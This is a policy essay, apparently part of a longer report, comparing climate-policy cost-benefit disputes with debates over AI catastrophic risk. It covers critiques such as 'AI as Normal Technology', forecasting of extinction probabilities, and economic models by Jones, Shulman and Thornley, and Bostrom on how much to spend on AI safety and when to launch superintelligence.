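Party politics explains the American decisions better than the critics' arguments do. The federal government reversed its policy on the social cost of carbon in 2017, 2021 and 2025, each time within months of a new party taking the White House, though the evidence about climate damage had not reversed. No Republican in Congress voted for the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidized clean energy, and no Democrat voted for the 2025 budget law that cut those subsidies.

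That law ended the tax credits for wind and solar power early, which Lomborg might approve of. But he wants the money to go to research, and the administration's 2026 budget request would have cut the Energy Department's office for renewables and efficiency by about three-quarters. *How much does Trump's anti-clean energy crusade cost?* (Mathis, 2026) reports that the White House has also spent billions steering companies away from wind power while increasing subsidies for coal. No cost-benefit critic in this debate has recommended paying companies not to build wind farms, and the government has adopted the critics' complaints about climate policy while ignoring most of their proposals.

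Current American policy has damaged clean energy less than the politics might suggest. *Glass Half Full* (Bermel, 2026) models the American power sector under current policy and compares it with a scenario in which Biden's subsidies and regulations continued. In the model, current policy still delivers 67 per cent of the emission cuts expected between 2025 and 2035, measured from 2021, and 74 per cent of the new clean capacity. The model leaves out some of the administration's other actions, such as freezing permits, which will lower these figures in the near term.

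Energy prices probably mattered too, because they give voters a reason to care about the cost of climate policy even if they have never read an economist. The EPA said its repeal would make vehicles affordable. But it is hard to explain the administration's choices as an effort to lower bills. Trump had promised to halve electricity bills, and Mathis reports they are rising.

Industry lobbying explains the repeal less well than one might expect. Jenks and Dewey describe the repeal as "largely unwanted by industry", and a trade association for electric transport sued to stop it. Companies had reason to worry, because federal regulation helps protect them from state rules and lawsuits over climate damage. Lobbying may well have influenced coal subsidies more, and Saudi Arabia, which has oil to sell, lobbied at COP31.

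The EPA began its reconsideration in 2025, a year before the energy crisis that accompanied the conflict with Iran, so the war did not prompt it. In *US Energy Secretary Chris Wright* (Walla 2026), Wright calls the price of the crisis "wildly worth paying" if Iran eventually stops being a constant threat to its neighbours. Advocates of deep emission cuts reason the same way about the climate, accepting a large and certain cost now to remove an uncertain danger later.

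### Was any insurance policy dropped?

No government has adopted a policy like Cline's value-at-risk tax. Vehicle standards, power plant limits and clean energy subsidies slightly reduce the risk of extreme warming, but officials justified them mainly by their ordinary benefits.

Obama's working group published a second figure beside its main estimate, and this was the nearest thing to insurance in American policy. The group ran its models thousands of times with different assumptions and reported the damage at the 95th percentile, to show what a tonne would cost if the climate turned out much worse than expected. For 2020 this was $123 a tonne, about three times the main figure of $42. Agencies could use it to check whether a stricter rule would be worth having as protection against a bad outcome.

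The main estimates of 2017 had no such figure, and since 2025 there has been no official estimate at all. Its disappearance is the closest any of these cases comes to a government dropping climate insurance. But Trump justified the change in his 2017 order by citing the 2003 guidance, and in his 2025 order he complained of "logical deficiencies" and politicization. Neither order addressed Weitzman's argument about fat tails or used Manzi's and Cass's objection that other disasters deserve the money. The administration dropped this protection because it was removing climate policy in general, and the critics' work was useful to it mostly after it had decided to do so.

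## Which criticisms of AI risk priorities have the same form?

Some researchers and technology executives think advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, by escaping people's control or helping them do enormous harm. They want large precautions now, because it may be too late once the danger is obvious.

Critics argue that alarm about an AI catastrophe distracts from harm AI already does, that change will come slowly enough to manage, and that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of such a catastrophe. All of these arguments have close counterparts in the climate debate. The resemblance doesn't show whether they are right, because an argument that is sound about one danger can be wrong about another.

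### Distraction from present harms

Lomborg makes an opportunity cost argument that climate policy uses money that would do more good elsewhere, while the similar criticism of AI risk priorities is mostly about attention. In 2023 an editorial in Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on risk in public debate, quotes it alongside similar criticism from the Washington Post. The House of Lords also thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

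Sinha (2026) made the complaint more recently in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, writing that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" discussion of AI in September 2026, after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and the public resignation of a researcher at the AI company Anthropic.

Lomborg wants governments to do less about emissions, whereas the Nature editorial called for action to contain the risks that AI poses today. Some rules could address both present and future risks. Requiring companies to test their models and report accidents, for example, might uncover biased decisions as well as dangerous abilities.

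Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people care less about AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI's threats to humanity's existence, its present problems such as bias, or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

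Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years and how much it would matter. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings:

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
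| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The drop of 0.42 points is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The increases in the top row are the clearest result. People became more worried about catastrophe without becoming less worried about bias or misinformation, just as people who worried more about Covid did not worry less about the climate.

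*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in concluding from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants in the third experiment rated each risk on its own scale, so they could rate all of them high, but a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, someone would have to study what regulators and funders dropped when they took up catastrophic risk.

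### Change slow enough to manage

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a position on AI much like the lukewarmers' on warming. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies.

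Their forecast depends on separating what AI can do from what people do with it. In an example from a reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, building a better language model is an invention, turning it into a tool for legal research is an innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. The last two steps are slow even when the first is fast. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them learn by trial and error.

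In a July 2026 update, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, delivering it and taking responsibility for it. On that estimate, an AI that wrote code instantly would let an engineer finish only one and a half times as much work.

Reliability is another bottleneck. Narayanan's team found that the accuracy of AI agents rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks is very useful if they are always the same tasks, because a company can assign it only those. If it fails unpredictably three times in ten, someone has to check all its work.

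Evidence from late 2026 supports both sides. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust benchmarks such as the bar exam because such tests measure knowledge and leave out most of a lawyer's job. That objection is much weaker against the Remote Labor Index, which uses projects that clients paid for.

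The economist Jason Furman, however, called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, also from November 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect small gains in 2026, but so could someone who expects upheaval in 2030, so Furman's assessment does little to decide between the two views. The slow warming from 1998 to 2012 was poor evidence about the long run for a similar reason.

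Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of short-run evidence, even when it seems to favour them. When people became more receptive to their thesis after a disappointing OpenAI release, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called this "strange" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* and asked how reliable anyone's evidence was if one product could change their mind.

A better test will come from a forecast in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), which looked for agreement with the people behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than humans within a few years. The paper forecasts that systems will keep failing at routine real-world tasks until at least 2029, unless much stronger AI arrives first. Fable 5.2 still fails on most of the index's projects. If scores kept rising by the same number of points each month, they would reach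 100 per cent in mid-2028, though the remaining projects are probably the hardest.

So far, the economy has changed about as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, while the technology has improved very quickly. If the risks come mainly from deploying AI, as they think, slow adoption is reassuring because it gives people time to notice problems and fix them. But if a system could do great harm from inside one laboratory, or in the hands of one criminal group, it could do so before law firms and hospitals adopted it, and we can learn almost nothing about that danger from average productivity.

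Narayanan also said in July that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. He takes self-improvement seriously but doubts that it would quickly transform the world, because many of the obstacles are outside the laboratory. For example, a new medicine would still need clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years. This argument is good for medicine but weaker for harm, since someone who wants to do damage doesn't need a regulator's approval.

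Like the lukewarmers, Narayanan and Kapoor still need a plan in case their forecast is wrong. They make some allowance for catastrophe by recommending resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from whatever goes wrong. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), this includes protecting democratic institutions and building the technical skills needed for defence. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose measures that only make sense if superintelligent AI is hard to control, because they think these would do serious harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

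### Probabilities nobody can check

Manzi accused Weitzman of inventing the probabilities of extreme warming. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar charge about AI in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that the published estimates of existential risk from AI have no sound basis, though they don't object to giving a unique event a probability.

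An insurer estimates the risk of a car crash from past crashes by similar drivers, but no past event resembles human extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, which have not hit in recorded history, by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts. There is no comparable theory of how AI would escape control. That leaves personal judgement, and the judgements differ enormously. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another and then estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

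| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting experts | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

These differences matter a lot if governments multiply the probability by the loss. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. Some people also count everyone who might ever be born, which makes the loss so large that almost any probability would make AI the top priority. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes belief in God worthwhile. Nordhaus used his asteroid example to make a similar objection to Weitzman's infinite loss.

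They also argue that a good track record can't show whose estimate to trust. Imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster exaggerates the probability of every very rare event, by a factor of 10,000 if the true chance is one in a million. But most questions are about likelier events, on which the two agree. By the essay's calculation, exposing the exaggeration would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

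Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, few of them about rare events. Suppose both answered the same 1,000 questions about events whose true chances were spread evenly between zero and 1 per cent. About five of the events would happen, while the second forecaster's figures would imply ten. That difference would usually show which forecaster was better. Researchers could detect a general habit of exaggerating rare events, but they still couldn't tell whether skill on those questions carries over to forecasts about AI.

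Molly Hickman of Metaculus, a forecasting website, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that governments have to judge other dangers, such as nuclear escalation, without a useful record. Hickman also values seeing how estimates change. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and reached 70 per cent on 11 February 2022. Two days earlier, Al Jazeera had published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This is one success, chosen afterwards, and the forecasters could see troops gathering at the border. Nobody knows whether an AI catastrophe would come with such a visible warning.

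One of Hickman's examples shows, apparently by accident, that numbers also let readers catch inconsistencies that would stay hidden if every risk were called "very unlikely". Someone puts the risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the American power grid at 1 per cent. If the attack happened, this person would raise their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand. Those figures can't all be right, because 1 per cent of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the person's total.

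Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk is 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is 20 per cent. The average is about 2 per cent, though the risk is probably far lower. Someone who has to decide today should still use the average, because a small chance of a high risk can dominate the expected loss, as it can with extreme warming. But finding out which case is real would be very valuable, and Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal.

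Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure like 3 per cent shouldn't be treated as a measurement, but it is harder to say what governments should do about that. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, because a government should be able to justify its restrictions to reasonable people who disagree.

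That is a serious argument for caution about the most drastic measures, but as a general rule it would exclude nearly all insurance. A policy that helps even when the danger is negligible is worth having anyway, like home insulation that pays for itself. People buy insurance knowing that they will probably not need it. Cooper's point against Cass also applies here, because one can take a disaster seriously without knowing its exact probability.

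### Where the comparison breaks down

Climate scientists have a long physical record and well-tested physics, which limit how much they disagree about warming. AI researchers can measure how quickly capabilities are improving, but they have no equivalent of climate sensitivity or a damage function to link those improvements to a catastrophe. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but only for today's systems. The lack of a relevant record therefore weakens the case for confident reassurance as much as for confident alarm.

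The horizon is also much shorter. The researcher who resigned from Anthropic warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", and even the tournament's forecasts stop at 2100. Discounting matters much less over such periods. For a loss 200 years away, Cline's low rate gives a present value more than a hundred times as high as Nordhaus's rate does. A $100 loss in ten years has a present value of $86 at Cline's rate and $68 at Nordhaus's. The discount rate therefore explains little of the disagreement about AI, unless people are also counting generations far in the future.

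Lomborg's strongest complaint, that climate policy costs trillions, has no real counterpart in AI yet because safety budgets are small. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that taking even a 1 per cent risk at face value would mean raising spending "by orders of magnitude", which could hardly be true if governments were already spending heavily. The expense of safety work may become a better objection if budgets grow that much. For now, the larger possible loss is the benefit people would miss if governments slowed AI down.

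Fossil fuels also bring large benefits, but carbon dioxide is an unwanted by-product, and a solar farm can supply much of the same electricity without it. With AI, the ability that worries people is often the one customers pay for. A model that is better at biology, for example, may help design both medicines and pathogens. Delay could therefore lead to deaths as well as cost money. Economists have tried to calculate how many deaths, which depends on how long the delay is and how much risk it removes.

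Narayanan's own argument, however, weakens the economic case against some kinds of delay. He says that most of AI's economic potential already exists, and that clinical trials, regulation, unreliability and old habits are the obstacles to realizing it. If so, a pause in building more powerful models would cost the economy little for some years, because firms would still be learning to use the current ones. Restricting the use of existing models would cost much more. Someone who expects the next model to cure diseases within months has a stronger reason to oppose a pause than Narayanan does.

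Another reader of the 2024 essay explicitly compared AI risk to climate change. Economists can forecast emissions without climate policy and then measure what a policy adds, because a company gains nothing by cutting its emissions unless someone rewards it. AI companies have to make their products controllable to sell them, so the reader saw no way to define a future without safety work and thought this made the probabilities useless.

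The contrast is real but overstated. Climate researchers also struggle to separate the effects of policy from those of cheaper technology. And the market rewards only some of the safety that people need. A company has a strong incentive to stop its AI from deleting a customer's files, but much less incentive to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm people who never bought the product. A power station has little incentive to cut its carbon dioxide emissions for the same reason.

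## What do cost-benefit calculations say about reducing AI risk?

Lomborg uses cost-benefit analysis to argue for less climate policy, but the same method often supports doing more research on AI safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that even if the risk of catastrophe is only 1 per cent, it would be worth giving up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid it. They put current spending on AI safety at close to zero per cent of world output.

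It is harder to justify slowing AI down, because people would die during the delay whom a more capable AI might have saved.

### What is a 1 per cent risk worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) with the Covid pandemic. The disease carried a risk of death of about 0.3 per cent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output to limit it. Jones thinks a similar effort against AI risk could be worthwhile, since many experts consider that risk at least as large. He concedes that 4 per cent may not have been the right amount for Covid, so the comparison is only a rough guide to scale.

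American regulators' figure of around $10 million a life comes from people's choices about small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Removing a 1 per cent risk is then worth:

1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

That is more than the $85,000 the American economy produces per person in a year. Spread over one or two decades, it comes to roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income a year.

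But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and nobody knows how to do that. Suppose instead that a government spends 1 per cent of one year's output on safety, or $850 a person:

| Share of the 1% risk removed | Value per person | Return per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | $100,000 | $118 |
| A tenth | $10,000 | $12 |
| A hundredth | $1,000 | $1.18 |
| A thousandth | $100 | 12 cents |

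The same programme can be a bargain or a waste, depending on how well the research works.

### Jones's model

Jones puts these ideas into a model with a single danger ten years from now. In the standard version, the chance that AI kills everyone is 1 per cent if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a sum equal to one year's output would remove half of the removable part. If G is total spending, measured in years of output, then:

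remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^G

In the March 2025 version of the paper, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent, though in a third of the runs it was zero.

These percentages are much too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 per cent for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of output, or about $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, a reduction worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model's estimate of how far the risk falls apparently includes all ten years of spending, but its estimate of the cost includes only one.

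Charging for all ten years has the same effect on the answer as making the risk ten times smaller:

| Risk over ten years | Best yearly spending, as Jones reports it | Best yearly spending, with all ten years charged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of output | none |
| 1% | 15.8% | none |
| 2% | 23.2% | none |
| 5% | – | 8.3% |
| 10% | – | 15.8% |

With the full cost included, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 per cent. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimates of existential risk were 5 or 10 per cent, but those estimates were not limited to the next ten years. The best level of spending also falls quickly if the money is less effective. At a risk of 5 per cent, it drops from 8.3 per cent to nothing if spending a year's output would remove only a fifth of the removable risk instead of half.

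Jones's model is therefore a weak argument for spending a tenth of national income on AI safety. It is little help in judging smaller programmes, because its figure for effectiveness is an assumption. In the model, spending a full year of American output, about $28 trillion, removes only a quarter of the risk. When spending is close to zero, the first few billion dollars could easily reduce the risk far more per dollar.

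### Counting only Americans alive today

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a case for that kind of smaller programme. They wanted to show that governments should do more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They proposed a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and tested it with the government's ordinary rules:

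1. The measures lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.
2. Each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the measures save about 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7 per cent for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
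5. About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The measures pass the cost-benefit test even on deliberately harsh assumptions. If they lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think is a better estimate, the benefit-cost ratio is above 5. If the calculation also uses a more usual value of life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the ratio is above 20.

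The first step is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is a judgement. In Jones's model, spending the $400 billion, about 1.4 per cent of a year's American output, would lower the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume, although his model covers only AI.

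The evidence for the pandemic measures is better. One estimate puts the cost of Covid to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost. We can't infer anything about AI from this, but the AI part of the programme is cheap, at no more than $10 billion over the decade, or about $30 per American.

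On Shulman and Thornley's harsh assumptions, spending $10 billion on research is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that AI poses a 10 per cent existential risk over a century, or about 1 per cent a decade. The research would have to remove about 1/700 of a decade's risk on that estimate, or about 3 per cent of it on the forecasting experts' median of 0.38 per cent by 2100. Both seem achievable, though nobody has measured how much risk such research removes.

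Lomborg's objection about opportunity cost still applies. The $400 billion programme would save about 5 million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 each, which is far more than vaccines cost per life saved. AI spending would match vaccines on cost per life only if $10 billion lowered the risk by about 0.2 percentage points, a fifth of Ord's figure for a decade. As with climate policy, the objection matters most to a donor who could spend the same money on vaccines instead.

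### Bostrom's case against waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than almost anyone to draw attention to the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues that long delays could be deadly too. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that such an AI might cure. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

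His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it:

- Without it, people have 40 years left to live on average.
- With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. At that death rate, people would live for about 1,400 years on average.
- There is a chance x that the launch kills everyone immediately.

Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

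But "never" is an extreme alternative, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. These are some of the best waiting times, without discounting:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
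| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is worthwhile as long as it saves more people from an AI disaster than it loses to ordinary causes of death. Bostrom turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a 1-in-40, or 2.5 per cent, chance of dying each year. If the AI risk is 20 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting raises the chance of surviving the launch by 2 percentage points. Meanwhile, 2.5 per cent of people die, but a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the net loss is also about 2 points. The gain and the loss almost balance, which is why the best wait is only eight months.

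The 2.5 per cent is too high for a short wait. People have about 40 years left on average, but most won't die in the next few years. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent of the world's population. With 0.8 per cent in his formula, the best wait in this example rises from eight months to about eleven years, or about nine if the death rate increases as people age. At a starting risk of 5 per cent and the same rate of research progress, launching immediately is still best under the formula.

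A more elaborate version of the model assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. In this version, the best policy is often to finish the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also shows that the best launch date is earlier if the system keeps passing safety tests and later if it keeps failing them.

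### The replies to Bostrom

The first published objections appeared in the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, complained that the calculation ignores what people want, such as for their children to be happy or for the world not to end. A patient can refuse surgery, but in this analysis a planner decides for everyone. Bostrom answered that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He added that the view that only existing people count deserves some weight, though he would not argue that it is the correct one.

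Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected more strongly to leaving out future people. He wrote that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but as Habryka rightly answered, caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any.

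In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. He points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch would be worthwhile under the model even if it were certain to kill 97 per cent of people, provided the other 3 per cent could then live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept this, so a gain in average life expectancy can't be enough to justify a launch.

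Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Kulveit expected people to cite it in favour of moving faster anyway, and there is some sign of this. Jack Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarized the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Clark also wrote that it might make sense to slow down at the very end.

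### Why the answers differ

The three AI calculations make very different choices on the inputs that decided the climate dispute:

| | Jones | Shulman and Thornley | Bostrom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of catastrophe | 1% over ten years | About 1.9% a decade from AI, pandemics and nuclear war | Anything from 1% to 99% |
| Effect of the measure | A year's output removes a quarter of the risk | $400 billion removes 0.1 points | Each year of waiting removes between none and 99% of the risk |
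| Main cost | Lost consumption | Public money | Deaths during the delay |
| Whose welfare counts | An average American alive today | Americans, mostly those alive today | Everyone alive today |
| Left out | Future people, in the standard version | People abroad, smaller disasters | Future people, consent |

Counting future people would strengthen the case for research and for longer delays. The figure Jones reports rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent when he adds one future generation. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile for the sake of future people if it makes extinction less likely.

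Shulman and Thornley's programme passes a cost-benefit test even at a discount rate of 7 per cent, because the disaster they fear could happen within ten years. Their argument uses an ordinary value of life and doesn't depend on Weitzman's fat tails. Discounting affects Bostrom's results more, because most of the benefit he counts lies centuries ahead. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice in his model is to launch immediately with no discounting, but to wait 29 years at a discount rate of 3 per cent.

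### Research and delay

In a 2024 paper, Jones also studied whether to develop a dangerous AI at all, and found that people might reasonably accept quite large risks if AI also reduced ordinary deaths. People who accept those risks can still want more safety research to reduce them. Tom Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended Jones's model to allow for a pause to work on safety and for economic growth without advanced AI. Both changes weakened the case for accepting high risks.

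Bostrom's model also makes safety research look extremely valuable. Take the version with discounting and some risk aversion, and suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent. The best policy is to launch when the risk falls to 17.9 per cent if research lowers it by 10 per cent a year, but to wait until it falls to 4.1 per cent if research lowers it by 50 per cent a year. The faster research would prevent the deaths of almost 14 per cent of humanity on average, and would delay the launch by only about a year. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument against long delays should want to spend heavily on speeding up safety research.

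A pause without productive research could increase the total risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes the danger from existing AI systems, which continues while development stops. If this danger adds 0.1 percentage points of risk a month, a one-year pause in which researchers learn nothing adds 1.2 points. If their work reduces the danger by about 10 per cent a month, the pause adds only 0.7 points, and what they learn also makes later systems safer. The pause is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk from later systems by more than 0.7 points.

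Shulman and Thornley likewise treat research and delay differently. They recommend funding safety research under ordinary cost-benefit rules, and their calculation supports a $10 billion budget for it, but not a moratorium. They class paying scientists to stay away from dangerous technologies as an extreme measure that voters would reject, and they warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures for diseases.

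The downsides of a pause also depend on how it comes about. Bostrom worries that a government ban could push AI development into military programmes or less careful countries, or become permanent. He would rather the leading company used its lead for extra safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts that lead at only a few months. A wait of several years would need an agreement between competing companies or countries, and his calculations of how long to wait leave out the cost of enforcing one.
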